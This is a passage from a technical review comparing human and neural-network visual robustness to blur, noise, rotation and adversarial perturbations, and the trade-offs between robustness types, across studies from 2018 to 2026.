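The twelve experiments had 82,880 trials in total, and most had five or six participants. Low-pass blur, high-pass filtering, contrast, uniform noise and three kinds of local scrambling each had eight levels, and phase noise had seven. Three changes, such as removing the colour, were either present or absent. Rotation had four levels (0°, 90°, 180° and 270°). These angles avoid interpolation and empty corners, but they cannot show where accuracy starts to fall, so the rotation curve is much less complete than the blur curve.

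The three networks, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, date from 2014 and 2015. They did about as well as people on photographs without colour. People had a small lead for low contrast and phase noise, and a larger one for rotation, uniform noise, high-pass filtering and blur. De Cesarei and colleagues later found the same lead for blur in their Weibull curves.

As the images got worse, people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time. An accuracy curve cannot show this difference, because a network that always answers "bottle" and a person who guesses at random both score 6.25%.

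### A common scale of visual change

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared people and models over the whole scale of visual change, from 0 to 1. It measured visual change as 1 − VIF, which Hu, Salay and colleagues had used for frost and brightness.

Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 people online and tested 14 corruptions, including six kinds of blur. The task had 16 categories, 200-millisecond exposures and a mask, as in the 2018 experiments. People gave about 70,000 answers on altered images and 50,000 on originals. To build a curve, the researchers altered photographs with randomly drawn settings, measured the visual change in each, and calculated the accuracy at each level of change. They then fitted a smooth curve that can only fall as the change increases. The area under it is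 the average accuracy over the whole scale.

Two indices compare a model with people. If h(v) is people's accuracy at visual change v and g(v) is the model's, they are:

Human-relative index: HMRI = 1 − ∫ max(h(v) − g(v), 0) dv / ∫ h(v) dv

Superiority index: MRSI = ∫ max(g(v) − h(v), 0) dv / ∫ g(v) dv

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Suppose the area under people's curve is 0.80. The model's curve is lower over most of the range, where the area between the curves is 0.10, but higher under heavy damage, where the area between them is 0.02. The area under the model's curve is then 0.80 − 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.72, its HMRI is 1 − 0.10/0.80 = 0.875, and its MRSI is 0.02/0.72 = 0.028. The difference between the two total areas, 0.08, would not show that the curves cross.

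None of the 21 networks reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy under Gaussian noise. The best three, including DINOv2-giant, beat people only at a visual change above 0.85. Many people can no longer recognize the object at that level, as with Borji's altered images.

The gap was largest for blur. Under median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, a standard ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 0.53 and an HMRI of 0.635. Its MRSI was zero, so people's average accuracy must have been about 0.53/0.635 = 0.84. Further training on about 12,000 altered images raised the network's average accuracy to 0.69 and its HMRI to 0.83. ResNet-50 is an old design, but no network in the study matched people's accuracy under blur.

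Shen and colleagues also measured how consistent answers were before and after the damage. The best three networks were at least as consistent as people at every level of Gaussian noise. But this measure puts people at a disadvantage. No participant saw the same photograph twice, so people's consistency depends partly on whether different participants agree, while each network is compared only with itself.

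### Gaps in ImageNet-C

Shen and colleagues measured how much of the scale ImageNet-C's five severities cover. They divided the scale into about 40 equal steps and counted a step as covered if it contained at least 20 images.

| Corruption | Covered by ImageNet-C | Covered by the new test set |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 56% | 97% |
| Defocus blur | 54% | 92% |
| Motion blur | 33% | 97% |
| Glass blur | 33% | 95% |
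| Gaussian noise | 44% | 87% |
| Shot noise | 46% | 59% |

For Gaussian blur, the missing steps are at both ends of the scale. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images with a visual change below 0.5, so its average barely reflects performance under light noise.

Filling these gaps changed some rankings. Two versions of a network called NoisyMix had almost the same ImageNet-C accuracy under Gaussian noise, but the newer one had the higher average over the whole scale. Two other networks, SIN and SIN_IN_IN, swapped places. The new average weights every level of visual change equally, but Shen and colleagues note that someone who uses a network in the Arctic might give heavy snow more weight.

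People's curves did not differ significantly among five of the six blurs, or among four kinds of noise. Shen and colleagues suggest that one human experiment could therefore cover a whole group of similar corruptions, saving a lot of time. However, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the curves are equal. Networks can also react differently to corruptions that affect people alike. For example, most networks did better relative to people under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise.

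Because the scale is based on VIF, it does not cover rotation, translation or scaling.

### Objects in unusual poses

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on computer-generated 3D objects of 51 kinds. Each object was shown both upright and rotated in space, without a background, so that its surroundings could not give it away. People and models chose between two labels for each picture, so the guess rate was 50%.

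Twelve people saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed by a mask. All 24 then repeated the task without a time limit and took about two seconds per picture.

| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
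| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Turning the object did not reduce people's accuracy when they had unlimited viewing time, but at 40 milliseconds it reduced it by 20 points, to about the level of the image networks. Among the multimodal models, which take both images and text, only the two Gemini models came close to people with unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues could not establish why. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the weaker scores do not describe current models.

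The choice of pictures made the test harder for networks. Ollikka and colleagues selected the poses using another network, EfficientNet, which failed on 45 of the 96 turned pictures but fails on only about 14.5% of random poses. The five image networks averaged 80% on the poses that EfficientNet got right and 54% on the others. Weighting these scores by EfficientNet's usual failure rate raises their average from 67% to about 76%, which is still far below people, who were almost always right on both groups.

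Even when their accuracy was similar, the image networks tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, but not on the same ones as people who had only 40 milliseconds. All five networks called a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of the stretcher's thin legs, while most people got it right. People with little time had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, which has a similar outline, but the networks did not.

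These results give two points per observer rather than a curve. Measuring a full curve is difficult because people recognise an object more easily once they have recognised it at another angle. Most of the turns also reveal or hide parts of the object, which rotating a photograph does not. Ollikka and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on flat rotations handled them well but still had trouble with three-dimensional rotations.

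### LAION-C

Blur was unfamiliar to networks that had trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. Many newer models train on huge collections of pictures from the web, which contain plenty of blurred ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that good results on ImageNet-C therefore no longer show that a model can handle something new. They designed six artificial distortions that are rare even on the web:

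- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with a different small picture of a similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short strokes.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and separates the colours.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares lighter and darker.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with patches of other photographs.

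Each distortion has five levels, and the table gives the average accuracy over them. Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory, again with 16 categories, but with 2.5 seconds to look at each image. EVA-G is a large image network with the highest overall score of the models tested.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
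| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 84.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 50.2% |

By 2025, the best image network, EVA-G, was well ahead of people overall, reversing the 2018 result. Nearly all of its lead comes from the last three distortions. On the first three, it averages 57.7% and the average person 55.1%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also beat the average person overall, and stronger models have since replaced both.

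At the highest level, the stickers and shapes cover more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models do better than people on these images by working out the answer from the visible background rather than by recognising the object. Such answers count as correct, but this method would fail if the object appeared in an unusual place.

Models still made different mistakes from people. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their failures overlap only as much as expected by chance. It was at most about 0.45 between models and people. They conclude that higher accuracy has not made the models more like people.

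### Reanalyses of the older data

Two studies from 2026 reuse the graded distortions of 2018 and a second set of experiments, from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). The 2021 experiments added 85,120 trials by 90 people. Several people saw exactly the same images, so researchers can compare errors image by image.

*Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compares people with 18 models using rate-distortion theory. This branch of information theory describes how much information a system must keep to hold its errors below a given level. With 16 equally common categories, naming every image correctly takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If eight of the categories are animals and eight are objects, a system that can only tell animals from objects keeps 1 bit and has to guess among eight categories.

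The analysis starts from a table of how often each category received each answer. A program uses the pattern of mistakes to estimate the penalty each confusion carries for the system, assuming the system makes mistakes with low penalties more often than those with high ones. It then calculates the least information needed at each level of total penalty. The slope of the resulting curve shows how much more information it takes to reduce errors slightly, and the curvature shows how unevenly the slope changes along the curve.

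Most model families had steeper and more uneven curves than people. Their curvature was typically 1.3 to 2.2 times the human value, but it was 29 times the human value for networks that rely on small patches of the image. The curvature of vision transformers, which let distant parts of an image interact directly, did not differ significantly from that of people. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, was about as accurate as people but had a steeper and more uneven curve.

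The axes are information and error rather than accuracy and magnitude, so this does not mean that models have steeper psychometric functions. Caglar and colleagues found that systems with higher curvature lost accuracy more suddenly as the magnitude of noise grew, but more gradually under distortions that change the signal itself.

*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026), the second study, examined whether mistakes between two categories were more common in one direction. If a network calls 20% of clocks bottles but only 6% of bottles clocks, that pair has a difference of 14 percentage points. People showed some difference in 71% of pairs, with an average of only 4 points, while networks showed one in 54% of pairs, with an average of 14 points. The networks' errors therefore tended to fall into a few categories,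 as ResNet-152's did with bottles. The 71% figure is less certain than the gap between the two averages, since a single stray click is enough for a pair to count.

Both analyses are recent but use older data. The newest models in them, such as CLIP and the vision transformers, are several years old, so the results provide little information about the models of 2026.

### Multimodal models on rotated, rescaled and blurred images

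In most recent tests of multimodal models, the models answer questions about the transformation itself. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro and four Qwen models pairs of images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. In half of the pairs, the second image showed something else, so the guess rate was 50%. The table gives the accuracy of the two strongest models.

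| Images | Rotation angles | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90°, 180°, 270° | 99.5% | 92.7% |
| Sketches of objects | 90°, 180°, 270° | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Printed English letters | 10° to 90° | 74.3% | 89.3% |
| Characters from 50 scripts | 10° to 90° | 75.6% | 76.9% |

Both models handled changes of scale better. When one character was shrunk to between 10% and 90% of its size, they correctly matched at least 96% of English letters, but only about 80% to 83% of the characters from the 50 scripts. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising what an image shows and do worse when they can only compare shapes.

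All six models named the object in the photographs correctly every time. However, each question also included the upright original, so a model could have named the object from that image alone, and the perfect scores don't show that the models are robust to rotation.

Judging an angle is a different skill from recognising an object despite the angle. A classifier that ignored orientation completely would be perfectly robust to rotation and unable to say how far anything had turned. Three other tests are also about judging orientation or viewpoint:

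- In *RotBench* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro had to say how far a photograph had been rotated. Of 50 photographs, both models got five right at all three rotations and four wrong at all three. The hard ones included objects that look natural in several orientations.
- In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open-source models noticed 84% of the time whether an object had turned. When they had to choose among three ranges of angle, they were right 39% of the time, compared with 89% for people and 33% for guessing. Commercial models did better but showed the same pattern.
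- In *4MT-VLM* (2026), the task was to recognise a place from a new viewpoint. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 90% at the original viewpoint to 19% at viewpoints at least 45° away, while a human observer's fell from 100% to 82%. The models' combined accuracy was 15% at 135° and 23% at 180°, so this curve rises again.

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on descriptions of scientific charts. Blurring details that a model could not infer from the rest of the chart lowered the best models' quality scores by about 8 to 10 points, while blurring details that it could infer lowered them by only 1 to 3 points. Rotating the charts lowered scores by 19 points on average across the models. The study tested chart reading, and it blurred selected parts of each chart instead of blurring the whole image in increasing steps.

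There is good evidence that people still judge angles and viewpoints better than the open-source models of 2026. But none of these tests compares people and a 2026 model on the same curve for naming blurred or rotated objects. The gap for blur that Shen and colleagues found in 2024 may since have narrowed or closed.

### Can people have a worst-case curve?

All the human results so far are for average-case accuracy. To measure a worst-case curve for small pixel changes, researchers normally search for the worst changes by following the network's gradients, which nobody can calculate for a person's brain. They can instead attack networks and show people the resulting images.

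Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, ran experiments with several hundred people. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, and had to choose, with no time limit, the one that looked more like a cat. One version had a perturbation that pushed networks towards "cat", and the other had one that pushed them towards another class.

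With an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, people chose the networks' favoured version 52% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, but there were enough participants to show that the difference was not chance. The effect grew with the budget. A network not used to make the perturbations chose the same version 85.3% of the time.

The 52% comes from people choosing between two pictures of an omelette. They could still see that both were omelettes, so it is not an accuracy. When people had to name the object, they made few errors even at 16/255. In another experiment, with brief exposures and perturbations of up to 32/255, people's error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the same perturbations turned upside down. The perturbations therefore influence people, but much less than they influence networks.

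These experiments can only give an upper bound on people's worst-case accuracy, because the perturbations were designed for networks. The same is true of Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of people's accuracy on adversarially attacked CIFAR-10 images.

### Attacks on monkey neurons

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closer to attacking a brain directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing important for recognising objects. They fitted a neural network to predict the response at each site, used its gradients to design perturbations, and showed the altered images to the monkey. Over six days, they used each day's new recordings to improve the network for the next day's attack.

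For a site with response r(x) to image x, they defined sensitivity as:

s(ε) = (1/σ) × average over x of max { |r(x + δ) − r(x)| : ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

Here σ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered images. Dividing by σ allows comparison between neurons and the units of an artificial network.

Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The gap between these two networks and the neurons may be larger than measured, since the attack on the neurons relied on an imperfect model and could have missed stronger perturbations. Better modelling increased the effect of the smallest perturbations 2.7 times between the second day and the sixth.

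The changes could be very small. On average, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 4 was enough to make a site respond as strongly to an image from its least preferred class as to one from its most preferred class. By comparison, changing a single pixel from black to white has a norm of √3, or about 1.73.

Changing the response at one neural site does not show that the monkey would misidentify the object, because recognition depends on many neurons and each perturbation was designed to affect only that site. The experiment measures how much a neural response can be changed. It does not measure accuracy, so its results cannot be placed on a worst-case accuracy curve.

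### Searching for the worst rotation for a person

Engstrom and colleagues found the most errors in networks by trying 775 combinations of rotation and shift, which doesn't require gradients. Testing people the same way would require a new participant for each version of a photograph, because a person who has seen the photograph once will remember it.

Lapses, in which people recognise a photograph but click on the wrong answer, are another problem. If people lapse 1% of the time and make no other errors, the chance that all 775 answers are right is 0.99⁷⁷⁵, or about 0.04%. Almost every photograph would count as a failure, although none of the rotations had caused an error. Even with ten versions, the chance is only 90%. The experimenter would have to show each failed version to more people and count it only if most of them got it wrong. This would measure the worst case for a typical person,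 since nobody would have seen all the versions.

### Viewing time, categories and training

The 200-millisecond limit puts people at a disadvantage, as the results for unusual poses show. This does not weaken the conclusion when people still outperform networks, as they did in 2018 and in Shen and colleagues' study. But if a network only matches people, they might outperform it with more time. Ollikka and colleagues make this point about the 2021 experiments, in which networks had caught up with people on many distortions. LAION-C allowed people 2.5 seconds, so brief exposure is a less likely explanation for the models' lead there.

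Grouping classes into 16 categories helps a network because confusing two breeds of dog no longer counts as an error. The results also depend on how the class probabilities are combined. Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the classes in a category. If a network gave every class the same probability, the category with the most classes, which is probably "dog", would then get the highest total. Li and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, which makes all 16 categories equally likely in this case. The choice affects the curve most when images are heavily damaged, because the network's predictions are least certain then.

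Training on a distortion can reverse the result. Geirhos and colleagues trained separate copies of ResNet-50, each on one distortion, and each copy beat people by a large margin on that distortion. But the networks had seen a huge number of distorted images, and the people had no comparable practice.

In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) trained twenty people and six networks on the same 800 noisy photographs in 16 categories. Before training, the networks needed much clearer images than people did. After training, the networks tolerated more noise than people had before training, but did not differ significantly from trained people.

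In a second experiment, people who practised on either noisy animals or noisy objects got better at recognising other noisy images from that group, but not from the other group. Standard networks that practised on one group improved on both. When Jang and Tong first trained the networks on moderate noise, until they performed as well as unpractised people, further practice helped only with the group practised. This suggests that people have already learned to deal with noise in general from everyday experience, such as seeing things through rain or snow. Comparing people with a network trained only on clear photographs therefore tests the network's training data as well as its design.

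## Does robustness to one kind of perturbation carry over to another?

Training a network to handle one kind of perturbation may not help it with others, and may even make it worse at them. For example, the ℓ∞-trained MNIST model of Engstrom and colleagues became less robust to shifts. Gains sometimes carry over between similar perturbations, but rarely between pixel changes and rotations, so one curve can't describe a model's robustness in general.

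### Why the two can conflict

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used an artificial task to show how robustness to pixel changes can rule out robustness to shifts. In a version with numbers chosen for illustration, each image has one special pixel and 10,000 ordinary ones, and pixel values can be negative. The special pixel averages +1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ordinary pixels average +0.02 in class A and −0.02 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier can use the special pixel alone or add up all the ordinary ones. Either method is right about 98% of the time.

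An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.04 can lower every pixel of a class A image by 0.04. The sum of the ordinary pixels then averages −200 instead of +200, so a classifier that relies on the sum is almost always wrong. The attack hardly changes the special pixel. A small shift leaves the sum about the same but moves the special pixel away from the position the classifier uses. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, the special pixel can be in any of 49 places, and many ordinary pixels have values just as large.

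Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can do well against both perturbations in this task. As the number of possible places grows, the lowest achievable average of the two error rates approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing. They point out that such tasks are much simpler than classifying real images, so the proof does not show that the conflict is unavoidable for photographs.

### Training against both at once

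They then measured the conflict on real images. For each training image, they generated a pixel attack and a harmful combination of rotation and shift. The "max" method trains the network on whichever of the two gives the higher loss, to defend against an attacker who can choose the type of perturbation for each image. The "avg" method trains it on both, to keep the average error over the types low.

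The table gives results for 1,000 test images. The pixel attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. The spatial attacks used rotations up to 30° and shifts up to 3 pixels. "Both" is the share of images that the network labels correctly under every attack of either type, and "mean" is the average of its accuracy under pixel attacks and its accuracy under spatial attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10, both | CIFAR-10, mean | MNIST, both | MNIST, mean |
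|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel attacks only | 8.7% | 40.0% | 0.2% | 45.8% |
| Rotations and shifts only | 0.0% | 41.3% | 0.0% | 47.3% |
| "Avg" | 65.2% | 73.0% | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| "Max" | 65.7% | 72.4% | 83.8% | 87.6% |
| Best possible without a conflict | 71.0% | 76.8% | 91.4% | 93.0% |

The last row gives the result for a hypothetical single network that matches each specialist on that specialist's type of attack. Combined training worked far better than either kind of specialised training, but fell about 4 to 9 points short of this ideal. The differences between "avg" and "max" are too small to matter with 1,000 images.

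Some of this loss of robustness may come from the training method rather than a real conflict. On CIFAR-10, rotated and shifted images have black areas at the edges, so a program could easily detect them and send them to the network trained on rotations, and send all other images to the network trained on pixel attacks. Tramèr and Boneh note that this would reach the best possible mean, yet "avg" training did not find an equivalent solution.

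Robustness does not carry over reliably between norms. Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes. The networks learned to ignore faint pixels, which left gradient attacks in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms with no gradient to follow. The networks seemed robust as a result, but attacks that do not use gradients reduced their accuracy to about 50%.

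### Random rotations

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *You can't have it all*, studied random rotations and shifts rather than the worst-case ones that the spatial attacks above look for. They trained a series of networks on randomly rotated images, with the maximum rotation ranging from 0° to 180° across the series. For each network, they plotted how often its label stayed the same under random rotations and under PGD, the gradient attack described earlier. Networks trained with larger maximum rotations kept the same label more often under random rotations but less often under PGD.

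On CIFAR-10, an adversarial attack with an ℓ∞ budget of only 2/255 changed the label that a VGG16 trained on rotations of up to 180° gave to more than half of the images. A VGG16 trained on rotations of up to 60° withstood the attack better but was less consistent under large rotations. On MNIST, accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.3 fell from about 65% when the training images were not rotated to about 20% when they were rotated by up to 180°.

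There are two reasons for caution about the MNIST figures. First, Tramèr and Boneh's ordinary MNIST network scored 0% accuracy at the same budget, under a longer attack with many restarts. Kamath and colleagues' 65% may therefore partly reflect a weak attack, in which case the true drop is smaller. Second, training on digits turned by up to 180° requires the network to tell a 6 from an upside-down 9, which could make it depend on small details. But the same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where this second problem hardly arises.

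Conversely, networks trained against larger ℓ∞ attacks changed their labels more often under random rotations and shifts. Worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not show this loss of robustness. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, it was 5.9% for the ordinary network and about 9% for the ℓ∞-trained one. A worst-case test can miss the loss because an accuracy of 5.9% has little room to fall.

Kamath and colleagues also give a proof of the conflict, but it is less convincing than Tramèr and Boneh's. In their artificial task, one pixel stays in place under rotation, and the attack is large enough to reverse the average difference between the classes in every other pixel. If the fixed pixel carries no information, a classifier that is right on 95% of rotated images can be right on at most 5% of attacked ones. But in that case the attack turns a typical image of one class into a typical image of the other,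 so any accurate classifier would fail, whether or not it can handle rotations.

In *Can we have it all?*, the version published in 2021, Kamath and colleagues tried to reduce the conflict. Training on one kind of perturbation and then the other did not work, because the network lost much of the robustness it had learned first. They got a better balance by attacking randomly transformed images and gradually increasing both the transformation and the attack during training.

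### Turning the camera

Rotating a photograph is different from moving the camera around an object. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that lets users change a 3D scene and watch a network's predictions. Three of the five machine-learning researchers who tried it were surprised at how easily zooming or rotating confused an adversarially trained network.

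Sietzen and colleagues tested whether robustness to adversarial attacks carries over to changes in viewpoint by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained against ℓ2 attacks. They rendered four 3D objects from seven horizontal angles between −70° and 70°, at two heights and two distances. For each object, they measured how much the scores of the ten leading classes changed from their values at a reference angle, relative to the spread of all the class scores. The adversarially trained network's scores changed considerably more than the ordinary network's for three of the four objects.

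This is weak evidence of lower accuracy, because class scores can change a lot without changing the label, and four objects are a very small sample. A separate test measured accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds. The ordinary network got 22.3% right and the adversarially trained one 12.3%, barely above the 11.1% expected from guessing.

### Training on blurred surroundings

Some methods improve robustness to several kinds of perturbation. People see sharply only near the point they are looking at. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) suspected that constant exposure to blurred surroundings helps make human vision robust. Their method, R-Blur, adds random noise to an image and picks a point of focus, then blurs the image and fades its colours more strongly with distance from that point. They trained networks on such images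 and, during testing, combined the results from five points of focus.

The table shows their ImageNet results. The corruptions are 17 kinds of everyday image damage, and the attacks are ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations of several sizes. VOneBlock is an earlier method whose first layers imitate an early stage of the brain's visual system.

| Network | Clean | Corruptions | Attacks | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
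| Ordinary | 70.3% | 33.6% | 0.1% | 34.7% |
| Adversarially trained | 61.3% | 34.2% | 43.5% | 46.3% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 35.8% | 11.9% | 38.8% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 39.0% | 17.2% | 38.9% |

R-Blur improved accuracy on both corruptions and attacks but lowered clean accuracy by about ten points. Adversarial training improved accuracy on attacks much more than R-Blur did but hardly changed accuracy on corruptions.

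When Shah and Raj removed R-Blur's components one at a time, robustness to attacks fell most without the random noise during training, so blur was not the main reason for R-Blur's success against attacks. Blurring the whole image evenly, instead of more strongly towards the edges, made the network only slightly more robust than no blur. The 17 corruptions include defocus, motion, zoom and glass blur, but Shah and Raj did not test robustness to rotation, translation or scaling.

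### Noise inside the network

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested one method on 14 perturbations, including gradient attacks, rotation, perspective changes and motion blur. The method was inspired by neurons in the brain, which respond slightly differently each time an animal sees the same image.

They started with a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST. To prepare it for rotation, for example, they recorded how rotating the training images changed the values in an early layer, including which values tended to change together. They then added random noise with the same pattern to that layer and retrained the later layers on unrotated images, so that the later layers learned to tolerate the kind of internal change that rotation causes. The table compares this fitted noise with plain noise with the same strength but no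 pattern.

| Perturbation | No noise | Plain noise | Fitted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, a stronger version of PGD (ε = 0.16) | 0% | 4% | 33% |
| Rotation | 28% | 30% | 63% |
| Perspective change | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| Motion blur | 30% | 29% | 64% |
| Elastic distortion | 79% | 79% | 77% |

Fitted noise helped against every perturbation in the table except elastic distortion, which bends the picture unevenly. But each row describes a different set of networks, with noise fitted to that row's perturbation. Noise fitted to rotation, motion blur or perspective changes gave little or no protection against the other two.

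Robustness carried over between similar perturbations. Noise fitted to one gradient attack worked about equally well against the others, and noise fitted to random pixel changes worked nearly as well. Noise fitted to snow also helped with changes in brightness.

The best noise strength also differed between attacks and motion blur. Quadrupling the noise variance raised accuracy under AutoPGD from 45% to 55% at a budget of 0.10 but lowered accuracy under motion blur from 70% to 64%. Even against attacks, ordinary adversarial training did better than fitted noise, with 74% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1 compared with 57%.

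### A profile of curves

Gains in robustness to one perturbation often fail to carry over to others, so a test of general robustness needs a separate curve for each transformation. The perturbations in this reference would need at least five curves, for rotation, translation, scaling, blur and norm-bounded changes. Preble and colleagues' results come close to this for 14 perturbations, but they don't include translation or scaling. The 2025 benchmark LAION-C also reports results separately for its six distortions, and EVA-G's results differ widely between them, which is not visible in its overall score.

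A single score is still convenient for ranking models, but it requires a weight for each perturbation. Shah and Raj's mean weights clean images, corruptions and attacks equally, which puts the adversarially trained network first. If only corruptions count, R-Blur ranks first. If clean images and corruptions count equally and attacks don't count, VOneBlock ranks first with 52.3% and the adversarially trained network ranks last with 47.8%. The adversarially trained network ranks first once attacks make up more than about an eighth of the score and the rest is split equally between clean images and corruptions.

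The choice of perturbations also determines how much each type counts in an average score, even if nobody sets those weights deliberately. Shah and Raj's corruption score averages over four kinds of blur and three kinds of noise, so blur counts for more in total than noise, and rotation isn't included. The range of each test matters too, because extending only the rotation test from 30° to 180° could change how the models rank.

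The intended use can settle some of these choices. A camera above a conveyor belt may see parcels at every angle but always in focus, so its owner should give rotation a large weight and blur almost none. If any serious weakness is unacceptable, the lowest score in the profile is more useful than the mean. The CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr and Boneh trained only on pixel attacks scored 71% under pixel attacks and about 9% under rotations and shifts, for a mean of 40%.

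An attacker who can choose the type of perturbation for each image may push accuracy below the model's lowest score on any single type. If a model scores 80% on each of two perturbations, it could be right under both on anywhere from 60% to 80% of images, depending on how much its failures overlap. Separate curves do not show this overlap. In practice, it may be large. Tramèr and Boneh's "max" network for MNIST scored 89.6% under pixel attacks and 85.6% under rotations and shifts, and was right under both on 83.8% of images, compared with the roughly 77% expected if the two kinds of failure were independent.

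Separate curves for each perturbation also don't measure accuracy under combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh rotated and shifted images by part of the permitted amount and used the rest for a pixel attack. The combined attack reduced the "max" network's accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, although the network had been trained on both kinds of perturbation.
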